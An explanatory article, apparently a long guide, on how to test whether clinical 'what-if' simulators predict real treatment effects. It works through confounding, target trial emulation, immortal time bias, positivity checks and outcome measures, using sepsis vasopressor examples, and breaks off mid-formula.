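# How to test whether a clinical "what-if" simulation predicts the real effects of treatment

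## What a "what-if" simulation claims, and why accurate forecasts do not prove it

A clinical "what-if" simulator is a computer model that takes a patient's record, lets the user choose a treatment and predicts what would follow. Researchers also call such models patient world models or digital twins. Some are mechanistic, meaning that their builders write equations for the circulation, the lungs and other body systems and run them forward in time. Many recent ones are learned by training a neural network on a large archive of hospital records. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) uses a simulator to predict how patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, will react to fluids and to vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). A software agent can then compare candidate treatments before it prescribes one.

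A clinician who gives a patient one treatment never learns what the alternative would have done. A simulator predicts the outcome under each. How useful those predictions are depends on the simulator's *interventional validity*, meaning how closely the outcomes it predicts under a treatment match those that would occur if clinicians gave that treatment. A simulator can forecast what happened to past patients very accurately and still get the effects of treatment wrong.

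### A good forecaster at the bedside

In *TWICE*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on the intensive-care records of 127,332 patients at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. The network processes a hospital stay as a sequence of coded events (such as a blood pressure, a laboratory value or a drug order) and learns to predict each event from those before it. To make a forecast, it generates 50 possible continuations of a patient's record. If ventilation begins within a day in 10 of the 50, the predicted one-day risk of ventilation is 20%.

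The network's forecasts are good. On 19 outcomes, it matched the best of 144 model configurations that had the advantage of being trained on those outcomes, with an average AUROC of 0.836 against 0.834. (AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a patient who goes on to have the event above one who does not; a coin toss scores 0.5.) These forecasts are *factual predictions* because they predict the outcome under the care each patient actually received.

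Lyu and colleagues ask a what-if question by writing a drug order into the record, letting the network continue from there, and comparing the result with continuations that contain none of the drugs under test. One of their scenarios starts when a patient's potassium is dangerously high. Insulin lowers potassium, but potassium chloride adds more and would be expected to harm the patient. In the simulation, the chance that the next potassium reading would be back below 5.5 mmol/L rose by 1.8 percentage points with insulin and by 1.3 with potassium chloride. On this evidence, the two drugs would seem about equally helpful. In all four scenarios that compared a recommended treatment with its opposite, the opposite treatment failed to make the target value worse.

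The network had learned some real pharmacology. Insulin raised the predicted risk of low blood sugar by 3.1 points, while the other drugs in that scenario raised it by at most 0.6, and a stomach-protecting drug with no expected effect on any of these measurements barely changed their predicted values. The problems were in its predictions for the values that clinicians order the drugs to correct. Lyu and colleagues trace these problems to the reasons behind an order, many of which are never recorded. Clinicians start a vasopressor when blood pressure is low and not recovering, so in the archive a vasopressor order tends to precede low pressure, and a network that learns to continue such records may predict lower pressure after the drug. Similarly, a clinician may judge a high potassium reading to be false because blood cells burst in the sample tube. If so, the next reading will probably look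 normal whatever the patient receives in between.

A model can forecast well even if it gets the effects of treatment wrong. Lyu and colleagues took patients who had received one of the drugs and checked whether adding that drug to the record improved the forecast. Across 26 pairs of treatment and outcome, it did not. Adding a single drug order shifted the predicted risks by only a few hundredths, so even getting the direction of the effect wrong would barely reduce forecasting accuracy.

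### Two outcomes for every patient, one of them missing

In causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with the effects of actions, each patient has two *potential outcomes*: what would happen with the drug and what would happen without it. The *treatment effect* is the difference between the two, averaged over the same group of patients. Each patient's record contains at most one of these outcomes.

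Even the recorded outcome is usable only under a condition called *consistency*, which requires that the outcome recorded for a patient who took the drug is the one that "giving the drug" would have produced. This can fail when one label covers different things. For example, the medication entries behind TWICE are orders, so a patient with an entry may never have been given the drug.

The following example uses 2,000 invented patients, half with severe disease and half with mild disease. Clinicians give a drug to 80% of those with severe disease and 20% of those with mild disease.

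| | Patients | Received the drug | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 1,000 | 800 | 320 of 800 (40%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Mild | 1,000 | 200 | 16 of 200 (8%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| All | 2,000 | 1,000 | 336 of 1,000 (33.6%) | 180 of 1,000 (18.0%) |

Suppose also that, among patients of equal severity, chance alone decided who got the drug, so that the percentages in the upper two rows apply to all patients in that row. The drug then helps both severe and mild patients. If all 2,000 took it, 400 severe and 80 mild patients would die, or 24% of the total. If nobody took it, 500 severe and 100 mild patients would die, or 30%, so treating everyone lowers the death rate by 6 percentage points.

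The bottom row seems to show the opposite, with nearly twice as many deaths among the treated. This is due to *confounding*, because severity affects both who gets the drug and who dies. When the data contain no measure of severity, the confounding is *unmeasured*.

Suppose a developer trains a simulator on these records without the severity column. Its best possible predictions are a 33.6% risk of death for a patient on the drug and 18.0% for a patient off it. Its *calibration*, the agreement between predicted risks and the proportion of patients who have the event, is perfect in both groups. But when a user switches the drug from off to on, the predicted risk of death rises by 15.6 percentage points, whereas the true effect is a fall of 6 points. For the 1,000 patients who went without the drug, the simulator predicts a 33.6% risk with it, but the real figure would be 14.4% (80 severe and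 64 mild deaths). Training on two million records with the same pattern would only make the same wrong estimate more precise.

The problem is worse when a developer uses calibration to choose between two simulators. A simulator that also omitted severity but was right about the drug's effect would predict 24% with the drug and 30% without it. Those predictions fit the recorded 33.6% and 18.0% poorly, so a developer who selects on fit to the records will reject the correct simulator and keep the wrong one. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with cars. Drivers who know that their brake pads are old avoid braking hard, so the data contain hard braking only on good pads, where it works. If nobody recorded the age of the pads, a simulator that models only new pads will match the data better than one that models the whole fleet.

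### When a what-if answer can be trusted

With severity back among its inputs, the simulator can learn all four percentages in the upper rows of the table, and its what-if answers are correct. This works because treated and untreated patients of equal severity are *exchangeable*, meaning that they would have fared alike under the same treatment, so either group can stand in for the other. The treated and untreated patients as a whole are not exchangeable. Without the drug, 42.0% of the treated would have died, compared with the 18.0% of the untreated who did. For real records, the corresponding assumption is no unmeasured confounding, which means that the record contains everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Nobody can confirm this from the record alone, because that would require data on factors that were never recorded.

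A separate requirement, *positivity*, is that every kind of patient under study must have some chance of receiving each treatment. In the example, 200 severe patients went without the drug, and the 50% figure is based on them. If the hospital had given the drug to every severe patient, the records would contain no data for estimating that figure. The simulator would still produce a number by extrapolating from other data.

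*A Patient World Model for Early Forecasting of Digital Health Campaign Outcomes* (Wang, 2026) reports what can happen when a model is used outside the range of its data. The model follows patients who see online advertisements for a heart drug. Using the first four weeks of data and the advertisements each patient later saw, it forecast the remaining volume of new prescriptions through week 52 with an error of 2.9%. Its forecasts of specialist visits, made from starting points up to week 26, were off by 4.5 to 7.5%. But when Wang removed all future advertising from the simulation, the predicted share of patients who would visit a specialist rose from 0.31 to 0.89, even though cutting advertising to a quarter had hardly changed it. In the records, a patient's advertisements stop after the visit, so the model had learned to treat a complete absence of future advertisements as strong evidence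 that a visit was imminent. A conventional comparison model made the same mistake, predicting 0.63, which suggests that the problem comes from the data and not from one model's design.

When consistency, exchangeability and positivity all hold, a simple formula recovers the effect. For a single treatment decision it reads:

risk if everyone gets treatment *a* = sum over patient types *l* of (share of patients of type *l*) × (risk among type *l* patients who got *a*)

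In the example this gives 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 8% = 24% with the drug, and 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30% without. The simulator that left out severity had in effect averaged over only the patients who got the drug, four-fifths of whom were severe, whereas the formula averages over all patients. A longer version, the g-formula, handles a series of decisions. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Medical world models in healthcare* that a simulator which generates a patient's future step by step under chosen treatments approximates the g-formula. They add that if exchangeability or positivity fails, the same computation reproduces past prescribing patterns instead of treatment effects.

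### A definition of being right

Cornish and colleagues turn interventional validity into an exact condition. Write *x* for what the record contains before the first treatment decision, and *a* for a sequence of treatments. Let *X*(*a*) be the course that real patients would follow under *a*, and *X̂*(*x*, *a*) the course that the simulator generates. The simulator is *interventionally correct* if, for every treatment sequence *a* and practically every starting record *x*,

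distribution of *X̂*(*x*, *a*) = distribution of *X*(*a*) among patients whose record starts as *x*.

For the 2,000 patients, a simulator that receives severity must return risks of 40% and 50% for severe patients and 8% and 10% for mild patients. A simulator that receives no patient information must return 24% and 30%. The second simulator can still be correct, but it is less informative.

The condition is demanding, since it covers every treatment sequence and the whole spread of outcomes, but it does not guarantee that a simulator is right about individuals. Suppose that of 100 severe patients, 50 would die without the drug and 40 would die with it. Perhaps the drug saves 10 of them and harms nobody. Or perhaps it saves all 50 who would otherwise have died and kills 40 of the 50 who would have lived. Both possibilities give the same two death rates, so an interventionally correct simulator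 could generate either pattern. *Same Predictions, Different Harms* (Qi and Xiong, 2026) studies how patient simulators can give the same risk under each treatment but different fractions of patients whom a switch would harm. The same limit applies to simulated images. *CaMeWM* (2026) presents a model that generates follow-up CT scans of tumours under different treatments, and describes its output as samples from the range of scans a treatment could lead to. Claiming that one of them is *the* scan this patient would have had requires further assumptions, because we never have scans of the same patient under both treatments to compare.

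### Why records alone cannot certify a simulator

Cornish and colleagues prove that an archive, however large, cannot show that a simulator meets the definition. They use a result known in causal inference for decades, that if some patients received anything other than treatment *a*, the data do not determine what would happen if everyone received *a*.

The proof uses a second world that differs from the real one only in outcomes that nobody observed. In the 2,000-patient example, 1,000 people went without the drug, so the records don't show how they would have done on it. By assumption, 144 of them would have died on the drug. Adding the 336 recorded deaths gives 480 deaths if everyone gets the drug, or 24% of all patients. In the second world, clinicians noticed something they never wrote down and withheld the drug from people likely to react badly to it, and 500 of the same 1,000 would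 have died on it. Deaths if everyone gets the drug then come to 836, or 41.8%. Nothing else changes, so deaths if nobody gets the drug stay at 30%, and giving it to everyone causes almost 12 extra deaths per 100 patients instead of preventing 6.

Every line of the records is the same in both worlds, including the severity column. A simulator that returns 24% is right in the original world and wrong in the altered one, and no test that uses only the records can show which world the hospital is in. Adding more patients does not help, because we have already assumed perfect knowledge of everything the records could contain.

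Even in a very simple model, this ambiguity can extend to whether a treatment helps or harms. *2-Step Agent* (2026) describes a case where a patient's outcome is a baseline score *x*, plus the treatment dose times its effect, plus noise. If past doses averaged +1 on some scale and each unit adds 1 to the outcome, the best prediction from the baseline score alone is *x* + 1. If past doses averaged −1 and each unit subtracts 1, the best prediction is still *x* + 1. The same predictor is therefore perfectly calibrated whether the treatment helps or harms.

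When two explanations fit the records equally well, choosing between them requires evidence or an assumption from outside the records. A randomized trial provides that evidence because it assigns treatment by chance, so a clinician's unrecorded impressions can't influence who gets it. Without a trial, an investigator can assume that there is no unmeasured confounding and defend the assumption on medical grounds, though Cornish and colleagues think it will rarely hold for typical data sets. They prefer the more modest aim of proving particular simulators wrong, using worst-case bounds that stay valid whatever the records omit.

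### How far existing systems go

*Beyond Generative AI* (Qazi, Nadeem and Yaqub, 2025) sorts medical simulators into four levels of capability. Fan and colleagues later specified the minimum evidence a developer should have at each level before anyone interprets the output clinically. The requirements accumulate, so a level 3 system also needs the evidence for levels 1 and 2.

| Level | What the system does | Evidence it needs |
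|---|---|---|
| 1. Temporal prediction | Forecasts the patient's course under usual care | Validation on outside data; calibrated uncertainty |
| 2. Action-conditioned prediction | Forecasts the course under a specified action | Tests that predictions move in the known direction when the action changes |
| 3. Counterfactual rollouts | Compares courses under alternative actions | A comparison fixed in advance and modelled on a trial; checks on positivity and hidden confounding; agreement with randomized evidence |
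| 4. Planning and control | Uses its simulations to choose actions | A safety case; staged testing on new patients; monitoring after release |

Most of the systems that Qazi and colleagues reviewed reach only level 1 or 2. Models of hospital records are mostly at level 1. The few examples of level 4 come from robotics, where each action is a physical movement recorded exactly in the data. This had changed only a little by July 2026. Of ten representative systems that Fan and colleagues graded, one is at level 1, seven are at level 2 and two are at level 3.

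A system at a high level can still be wrong, because the scale grades what a system does, not whether it does it correctly. The simulator without severity belongs at level 3 because it compares death rates with and without the drug, yet it gets the direction of the effect wrong. Developers' own descriptions are not a reliable guide to a system's level either. *EHRWorld* (2026) says its simulator of hospital stays models the patient's condition as a "fully causal and dynamic process", but Fan and colleagues place it at level 2 because it does not explicitly compare alternative treatments. They also observe that each step up the scale adds assumptions that cannot be verified by checking the system's accuracy under the care patients actually received.

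Qazi and colleagues see two main reasons why the field has stalled at the lower levels. Outside robotics, developers seldom define a treatment precisely, with a dose, a time and safety limits. They also seldom measure interventional validity, so a simulated future can look realistic but be wrong about what the treatment does. For systems that aim at level 3, Qazi and colleagues recommend that developers test on data from several sites, including some held out of training, compare the predictions with matched cohorts or natural experiments, and have clinicians judge the simulated courses. They also recommend that scoring prioritize outcomes relevant to a decision, such as survival and adverse events, over the realism of an image or the accuracy of the next predicted code.

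## Stating the treatment comparison to be tested

A claim such as "the model can simulate vasopressors" is too vague to test, because it doesn't specify the patients, the alternative treatment or the follow-up period. Researchers can make it testable by describing a *target trial*, the randomized trial they would run if they could, and imitating it with existing records. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) lists what the trial's protocol must specify: who is eligible, the treatment strategies, how patients are assigned to them, the outcome, the follow-up, the effect of interest and the analysis plan.

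A tester uses this protocol twice. It defines the *reference estimate*, the independent estimate of the treatment effect against which the tester compares the simulator, and it also defines the simulation to run. The claim then becomes:

|simulated effect − reference estimate| ≤ margin of acceptable error

Both effects are differences between the same two strategies, in the same kind of patients, over the same period.

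### A protocol for early against delayed vasopressors

In septic shock, an infection lowers blood pressure so far that organs don't get enough blood. Clinicians treat it with fluids and vasopressors but disagree about how soon to start the vasopressor. In *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock*, Hamadtalla, Mohammed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies of this question. The studies' definitions of "early" ranged from 25 minutes to three hours, measured from triage, recognition of shock, the first low blood pressure or the first dose of fluid, depending on the study. A patient who starts a vasopressor an hour after triage may have received anywhere from no fluid to three litres by then.

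The results varied just as widely. In one study, patients who got the drug before reaching hospital died at 0.42 times the rate of the others. In another, patients who got it within an hour of their first fluid died at 1.83 times the rate of those who got it later. Hamadtalla and colleagues attribute this variation to both mismatched definitions and confounding by severity. A developer who could choose a definition afterwards could find support for almost any simulated effect.

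The protocol below follows ARISE FLUIDS, a randomized trial of 1,000 patients in Australia, New Zealand and Ireland. Howe, Macdonald and colleagues (2025) describe its design in *Australasian Resuscitation In Sepsis Evaluation*.

| Part | Protocol | In the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults in an emergency department with suspected infection, antibiotics started, lactate above 2.0 mmol/L, and systolic pressure below 90 or mean pressure below 65 mm Hg despite at least 1 litre of fluid. No more than 2 litres of fluid so far, and no more than 6 hours since arrival | Use only records that meet every criterion |
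| Start of the clock | The moment the patient meets the last criterion | Cut the record off here for both strategies |
| Early strategy | Stop fluid resuscitation and start a vasopressor within 1 hour. Give 250 ml of fluid at a time only for listed signs of poor circulation | Apply the rule at every step |
| Delayed strategy | Give up to 1 litre of fluid in the first hour, then 500 ml at a time. Start a vasopressor if mean pressure is still below 65 after 30 ml of fluid per kg of body weight | Apply the rule to the simulated blood pressure at every step |
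| Duration | 24 hours, or until the patient moves to an ordinary ward | End both rules at the same point |
| Afterwards | Usual care | Generate usual care under both strategies |
| Follow-up | 90 days, counting deaths from any cause | Run every simulated course to day 90 |

Some entries differ from the trial. Follow-up in the trial started at randomization, up to two hours after a patient met the last criterion, but records contain no moment of randomization. Clinicians in the trial could also judge when a patient had received enough fluid, whereas a simulation needs a rule that a computer can apply. The comparison here uses deaths instead of the trial's main outcome, days alive and out of hospital, because the choice of outcome is a separate problem. The trial also excluded patients whose clinician thought either treatment unsuitable. Records rarely contain that judgement, and there is no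 good substitute for it.

The treatment comparison needs to specify care after the first day because the simulator has to fill in that part of the record. If the tester copies in the treatments each patient really received, a simulated patient who has recovered may still get drugs meant for someone deteriorating. Having the simulator generate usual care avoids this, but the test then also depends on how well it predicts clinicians' decisions.

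The protocol must also say whether the comparison is meant to measure the effect of being assigned to a strategy or of following it fully. In the ARISE FLUIDS trial, 86.5% of the early group and 67.6% of the delayed group received a vasopressor within 24 hours (Peake, Macdonald and colleagues, 2026). A simulation that gives the drug to everyone in one arm and nobody in the other creates a much larger difference in treatment. In the 2,000-patient example, treating everyone instead of nobody lowers the death rate by 6 percentage points. Treating 86.5% instead of 67.6% would lower it by only 1.1 points, assuming the average effect is the same in the additional 18.9% of patients treated.

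### Starting the clock

In a randomized trial, patients qualify, receive their assignment and begin follow-up at almost the same time. An analyst working from records has to line these moments up, and mistakes are common. *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* (Hansford, McAuley and Cashin, 2025) reports that 70% of 200 sampled observational drug studies had at least one bias from their design.

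One such mistake creates *immortal time*, a stretch of follow-up during which patients in one group cannot die, because they had to survive it to be counted in that group. For example, suppose clinicians plan to give 100 patients in shock a vasopressor that has no effect, starting it at one hour in 50 of them and later in the other 50. In each half, 5 patients die during the first hour and 10 die afterwards, so the true death rate is 30% in both.

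An analyst who sorts patients by the treatment they actually received will count the 5 who died waiting for the drug as part of the delayed group. The early group then has 10 deaths among 45 patients (22%) and the delayed group has 20 among 55 (36%), so a useless drug appears to prevent 14 deaths per 100 patients.

A tester can make the same mistake even with a perfect simulator. Suppose the tester writes the vasopressor order into the record at one hour, runs the simulation from there and compares it with a delayed arm that started at time zero. Only the 45 patients still alive at one hour can receive the order, so the simulator correctly predicts 22% mortality for them and 30% for the delayed arm. Both simulations have to begin at time zero and include deaths before the first dose.

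For the reference estimate, Hansford and colleagues describe a remedy called *clone-censor-weight*. The analyst assigns a copy of every patient to each strategy, stops following a copy once the patient's treatment departs from that strategy, and gives the remaining copies more weight to make up for those removed. In the example, all 10 first-hour deaths count under both strategies. At one hour, each strategy loses 45 of its 90 surviving copies, so each remaining copy counts double and the 10 later deaths in each strategy count as 20. Both strategies then have the correct death rate of 30%.

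The distortion can be large in real data. Hansford and colleagues cite a study of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer in which a design with immortal time gave a hazard ratio of 0.56, suggesting that the drug greatly reduced the death rate. When the researchers copied the design of an actual trial, the ratio was 1.12, which agreed with the trial's result.

A related error is to choose patients using information from after time zero. *Effects of very early start of norepinephrine in patients with septic shock* (Ospina-Tascón et al., 2020) initially included only patients who needed vasopressors for at least six hours, which left out anyone who died or recovered sooner, although it also included an analysis with shorter courses. Restricting a study to people who eventually received a vasopressor causes a similar problem, because it removes the patients for whom delay made the drug unnecessary.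 In ARISE FLUIDS, about a third of the delayed group received no vasopressor in the first 24 hours.

### What counts as one intervention

The early strategy changes other care as well as the timing of a drug. In ARISE FLUIDS, patients in the early group also received about 1.1 litres less fluid over 24 hours. In CLOVERS, an American trial of a similar comparison, 67.3% of the early-vasopressor group went to intensive care, against 59.2% of the other group (Shapiro, Douglas and colleagues, 2023, *Early Restrictive or Liberal Fluid Management for Sepsis-Induced Hypotension*). If a tester adds a vasopressor to the record and leaves the fluids unchanged, the simulation represents a treatment that neither trial studied. The tester should edit the fluids too, because the strategy sets them. The simulator should predict admission to intensive care, because it wasn't part of the CLOVERS protocol.

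Many treatments come as bundles like this. In *Intervention Granularity Matters*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited 945,707 patient-hours in MIMIC-IV, a public archive of intensive-care records. For each recorded item, they divided its frequency during a treatment by its frequency overall. Dialysis was under way in 40,604 of the hours, so an item that occurs only during dialysis has a ratio of 23.29 (945,707 ÷ 40,604). Twenty parameters of the dialysis circuit had exactly that ratio. If a tester adds one of them to the record of a patient who isn't on dialysis, the edited hour contains a combination that never occurs in the data.

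Wang and colleagues draw two rules from the audit. A tester should edit components together if they occur only together, and should recalculate any summary that depends on them. For example, the archive includes a total that converts all of a patient's vasopressors into an equivalent dose of norepinephrine. If the tester removes one drug without recalculating the total, the record becomes inconsistent because the total still includes that drug.

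The audit shows that certain items never occur outside their parent treatment. They can occur without one another, so the phrase "never appear apart" in the paper's abstract suggests more than the audit establishes. Of the hours on a ventilator, 66.4% had no ventilator settings recorded and only 16.5% had all five that the team studied.

The team then tested whether it matters if an edit changes one ventilator setting or several together. They used Clin-JEPA, a model that converts each hour of a patient's record into a long list of numbers and predicts the next hour's list. For each of 1,019 occasions when a patient went onto a ventilator, they found another patient whose previous 24 hours were similar. They copied either one or all of that patient's available ventilator settings into the first patient's record and measured how much the prediction changed. Single settings changed it by 3.0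 to 4.2% on average, and the full set by 4.8 to 6.6%. The full set had the larger effect for all five settings, even after the team adjusted for how much each edit changed the model's input.

The result shows that the model responds differently to a full set of settings than to a single one, which is all Wang and colleagues claim. They measured the distance between two predictions and had no real outcome to compare either with. A larger change could be in the wrong direction, as it is in the simulator without severity, which reacts more strongly to the drug than a correct one would. A tester who preferred the more responsive simulator would therefore choose the wrong one. As with the drug orders in TWICE, a high oxygen setting may also change a prediction because it implies a sicker patient, regardless of the ventilator's effect.

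### Checking positivity before the test

The protocol may cover patients who almost never receive one of the treatments. A tester can find them by counting, before looking at any outcomes:

1. Select the eligible patients at time zero and group them by the recorded factors that influence treatment.
2. Count how many in each group followed each complete strategy, including its fluids and other components.
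3. Compare each count with a minimum chosen beforehand.
4. Block the simulator from comparing treatments in any group that falls short, so that a user gets "no estimate" instead of a number.
5. Report how many patients this removes, and limit the claim to those who remain.

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 severe patients in the example also have very high lactate, and that clinicians gave the drug to nearly all of them. With a minimum of 50 patients per treatment, the check gives:

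| Group | With the drug | Without it | Comparison allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, very high lactate | 97 | 3 | No |
| Other severe | 703 | 197 | Yes |
| Mild | 200 | 800 | Yes |

With three untreated patients, the observed death rate can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%. Even with 50 patients, the standard error is about 7 percentage points when the true risk is 50%. This minimum is therefore enough to show that the treatment was a real option, but too small to measure an effect precisely within one group. If the claim concerns a particular group, the minimum should be much higher.

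With dozens of factors, groups become too small to count, so analysts instead estimate each patient's probability of receiving each treatment. In *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared norepinephrine alone with norepinephrine plus a second drug. They removed 620 of the 3,035 patients because at least one option had an estimated probability below 1% or above 99%. They also did not estimate the effect of adding epinephrine in patients with chronic liver disease, because only 27 of those patients had received it.

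When a strategy lasts many hours, researchers need to count the patients still following it at each step. If 10% of those remaining depart from it every hour, 53% are left after six hours and 8% after 24. A simulator can generate the full day for everyone, but there would be few real patients left to check it against.

### What to fix before seeing results

Reasonable analysts can make different choices at each of these stages, and the choices affect the estimate. For patients on low doses of norepinephrine, Zhang and colleagues estimated that adding epinephrine lowered the death rate by 10.9 percentage points. The estimated reduction was 5.3 points when they allowed six hours instead of three for epinephrine to start, and 19.0 points when they kept the patients they had removed for poor positivity. They reported all three estimates, but a developer who saw the results before choosing an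 analysis could pick the one that agreed best with a simulator.

To prevent this, the tester should register the plan publicly, with a date, before comparing any simulated effect with the reference. *Target Trial Emulation with the R Package TTE* (2026) warns against choosing statistical models after seeing treatment effects unless the diagnostics were set in advance. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that only 17 of 49 studies that imitated a specific trial had publicly registered a protocol.

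The registration should identify the exact model version, including its weights, the code that prepares its input and the number of courses it generates per patient. If the developer retrains the model after seeing the result, the new version needs a new test. The registration should also include the full protocol, the source of the reference estimate, the method for calculating it (for example, matching patients) and the positivity limits.

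The stated comparison must also include a margin of acceptable error, which should depend on the decision at stake. Shapiro and colleagues designed CLOVERS to detect a fall in mortality from 15% to 10.5%. A simulator that is wrong by 4.5 percentage points could miss that benefit entirely or predict it where none exists, so the margin has to be smaller, perhaps 2 points.

The plan should include a rule for handling uncertainty in the reference result. CLOVERS found a difference of −0.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.4 to 2.6. If a simulator predicted −2, its error would appear to be only 1.1 points. But across the trial's interval, the prediction could be anywhere from 4.6 points too low to 2.4 points too high, even ignoring uncertainty in the simulation. A sensible rule is to pass the simulator only if that whole range lies within the margin, fail it if the whole range lies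 outside, and otherwise call the test inconclusive. This test would be inconclusive under that rule, even though the reference trial had 1,563 patients.

Registration gives the strongest protection when nobody yet knows the reference result. The CLOVERS result has been public since 2023, so a developer could have tuned a simulator to match it. According to Hamadtalla and colleagues, the 2026 international sepsis guidelines list five randomized trials of vasopressor timing that are still in progress. A developer could register predictions for those trials before the results are known.

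## Choosing outcomes and error measures that bear on the decision

The vasopressor protocol counts deaths within 90 days. A clinician choosing between treatments needs to know whether the patient will survive and what harm the treatment may do. Developers usually have easier things to score, such as how realistic a generated scan looks, how often the model correctly predicts the next event in a record, or how close a simulated laboratory value comes to the measured one. A single record can supply thousands of these targets but only one survival outcome. A simulator can score well on the easier targets and still be wrong about both survival and harm.

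A generated scan of a shrunken tumour can look real whether or not the drug would have shrunk it. Next-event accuracy is an average over a whole hospital stay, and most of the entries are routine and barely depend on the treatment being tested. Laboratory values are more relevant to the decision, but they are *surrogate outcomes*, measurements that stand in for an outcome patients care about. A surrogate misleads when the drug also affects survival in ways the measurement doesn't capture.

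### A surrogate that misled

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress those beats, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing them saves lives. Its investigators first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients, then randomized only the 1,727 whose extra beats a drug had suppressed. The surrogate outcome, extra heartbeats, had therefore already improved in every randomized patient.

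*Preliminary report* (1989) reported that after an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). The investigators stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) gave the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or almost 5 extra deaths per 100 patients.

A simulator that predicted every patient's heart rhythm perfectly would have made these drugs look beneficial, and no test based on heart rhythm would have revealed the problem. The extra beats were a sign of danger, but the danger remained when these drugs suppressed them.

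The result applies to particular drugs in particular patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that the medical field later stretched it to kinds of heart disease that the trial had not studied. Likewise, a surrogate that has worked in one setting may not work in another. Before using blood pressure or lactate in place of survival, a tester needs trials of similar drugs in similar patients in which changes in the measurement tracked changes in survival. Without such trials, laboratory values can still reveal a faulty simulator, as potassium did with TWICE, but they cannot show that a simulator predicts survival correctly.

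### When an error changes the choice

Suppose that the drug in the 2,000-patient example also causes 3 major bleeds per 100 patients treated, and that patients and clinicians regard a major bleed as half as bad as a death. The drug prevents 2 deaths per 100 mild patients, so for them:

net benefit = deaths prevented − 0.5 × bleeds caused = 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 per 100

This slightly favours treatment. If a simulator predicts deaths correctly but predicts 5 bleeds, the net benefit becomes 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, which favours withholding the drug. In severe patients, the drug prevents 10 deaths per 100, so the same error only lowers the net benefit from 8.5 to 7.5, which still favours treatment.

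Treatment stops being worthwhile at 4 bleeds per 100 in mild patients and at 20 per 100 in severe patients. The acceptable error for bleeding must therefore be below 1 per 100 in the mild group but could be many times larger in the severe group.

The advice depends on the weight given to a bleed as well as on the predicted effects. If a bleed counts as 0.7 of a death, the true net benefit for mild patients is −0.1, and even a perfect simulator would lead to advice against the drug. The tester should register the weight with the rest of the plan and report whether the advice changes over the range of weights that patients give to a bleed.

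### Rare harms, competing events and lost patients

Testing a bleeding rate this precisely takes many patients. The example has 200 treated mild patients, of whom about 6 would bleed. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1 to 6 per 100, which includes both the true rate of 3 and the wrong prediction of 5. Narrowing the interval to 1 per 100 on either side would take about 1,100 treated mild patients. Even if none of the 200 had bled, the true rate could be as high as 1.5 per 100.

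The simulation also needs enough runs. With 50 simulated courses per patient, as in TWICE, a harm with a 3% risk never appears for about one patient in five. Averaging over a large group solves this problem, but the estimate for a single patient remains rough.

Death complicates the count because a patient who dies in the first week cannot bleed in the second, which makes death a *competing event*. Suppose a different drug has no effect on bleeding but raises survival from 50 to 60 per 100, and 10% of survivors bleed later. Without the drug, 5 patients bleed. With it, 6 do, only because more patients survive. Scoring bleeds alone would make this drug look harmful. The tester should count deaths and bleeds together, and keep patients who died in the denominator for both the simulator and the reference. Averages among survivors can also mislead, since a treatment that kills the sickest patients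 can improve the average lactate of those who remain.

*Censoring* means that follow-up ends before anyone learns the outcome. Suppose that 20 of 100 patients transfer elsewhere and 24 of the other 80 die. Counting the transferred patients as survivors gives a death rate of 24%, and leaving them out gives 30%. If all 20 transferred patients went to a hospice and died, the true rate is 44%. Analysts often give extra weight to the remaining patients who resemble those who left, but this works only if the records include the factors that determine who leaves. Linking the records to a death register is safer. Farzi, Kipps and colleagues point out in *Concordance Plausibility Check for Intervention-Conditioned Human Digital Twins* (2026) that censoring leaves even a patient's actual course only partly observed.

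### Four ways to score predicted benefit

A tester also needs to summarize a simulator's errors over many patients. The measures below concern predicted benefit, which is the predicted risk without the treatment minus the predicted risk with it. They are easiest to interpret in randomized data, where treated and untreated patients are comparable. Checking the predicted risks under one treatment at a time is a separate task that requires reweighted cohorts.

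*Calibration of predicted benefit* is the agreement between predicted and observed benefit. The tester sorts patients by predicted benefit, divides them into groups, and compares the average prediction in each group *k* with the difference in outcome between its untreated and treated patients:

calibration error = sum over groups of (*n*ₖ / *n*) × |predicted benefitₖ − observed benefitₖ|

The simulator's score is 1 minus the ratio of this error to the error from predicting the average benefit for everyone. A perfect simulator scores 1, and one that does no better than predicting the average scores 0. In the 2,000-patient example, treatment actually prevents 10 deaths per 100 severe patients and 2 per 100 mild patients, an average of 6. A simulator that predicts 8 and 4 is off by 2 in each group, while predicting 6 for everyone is off by 4, so the simulator scores 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

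*Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects* (Chen, Aebersold and colleagues, 2026) applied this score to 17 methods, using two trials of aspirin after stroke with about 40,000 patients between them. Even simple methods predicted patients' outcomes accurately. But among International Stroke Trial patients held out of training, only 2 of the 16 methods with a score did better than the average effect. One random forest's score fell from 0.25 in training to −5.9 in these patients. This may be partly because aspirin helps most patients about equally, which would make the average hard to beat and mean that chance differences between groups can produce very low scores.

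The *concordance statistic for benefit* measures whether a simulator ranks patients correctly. The tester matches each treated patient with a similar untreated one. A pair's observed benefit *B* is +1 if only the untreated patient died, −1 if only the treated patient died, and 0 otherwise. Writing *b* for the pair's predicted benefit, the statistic compares two randomly chosen pairs:

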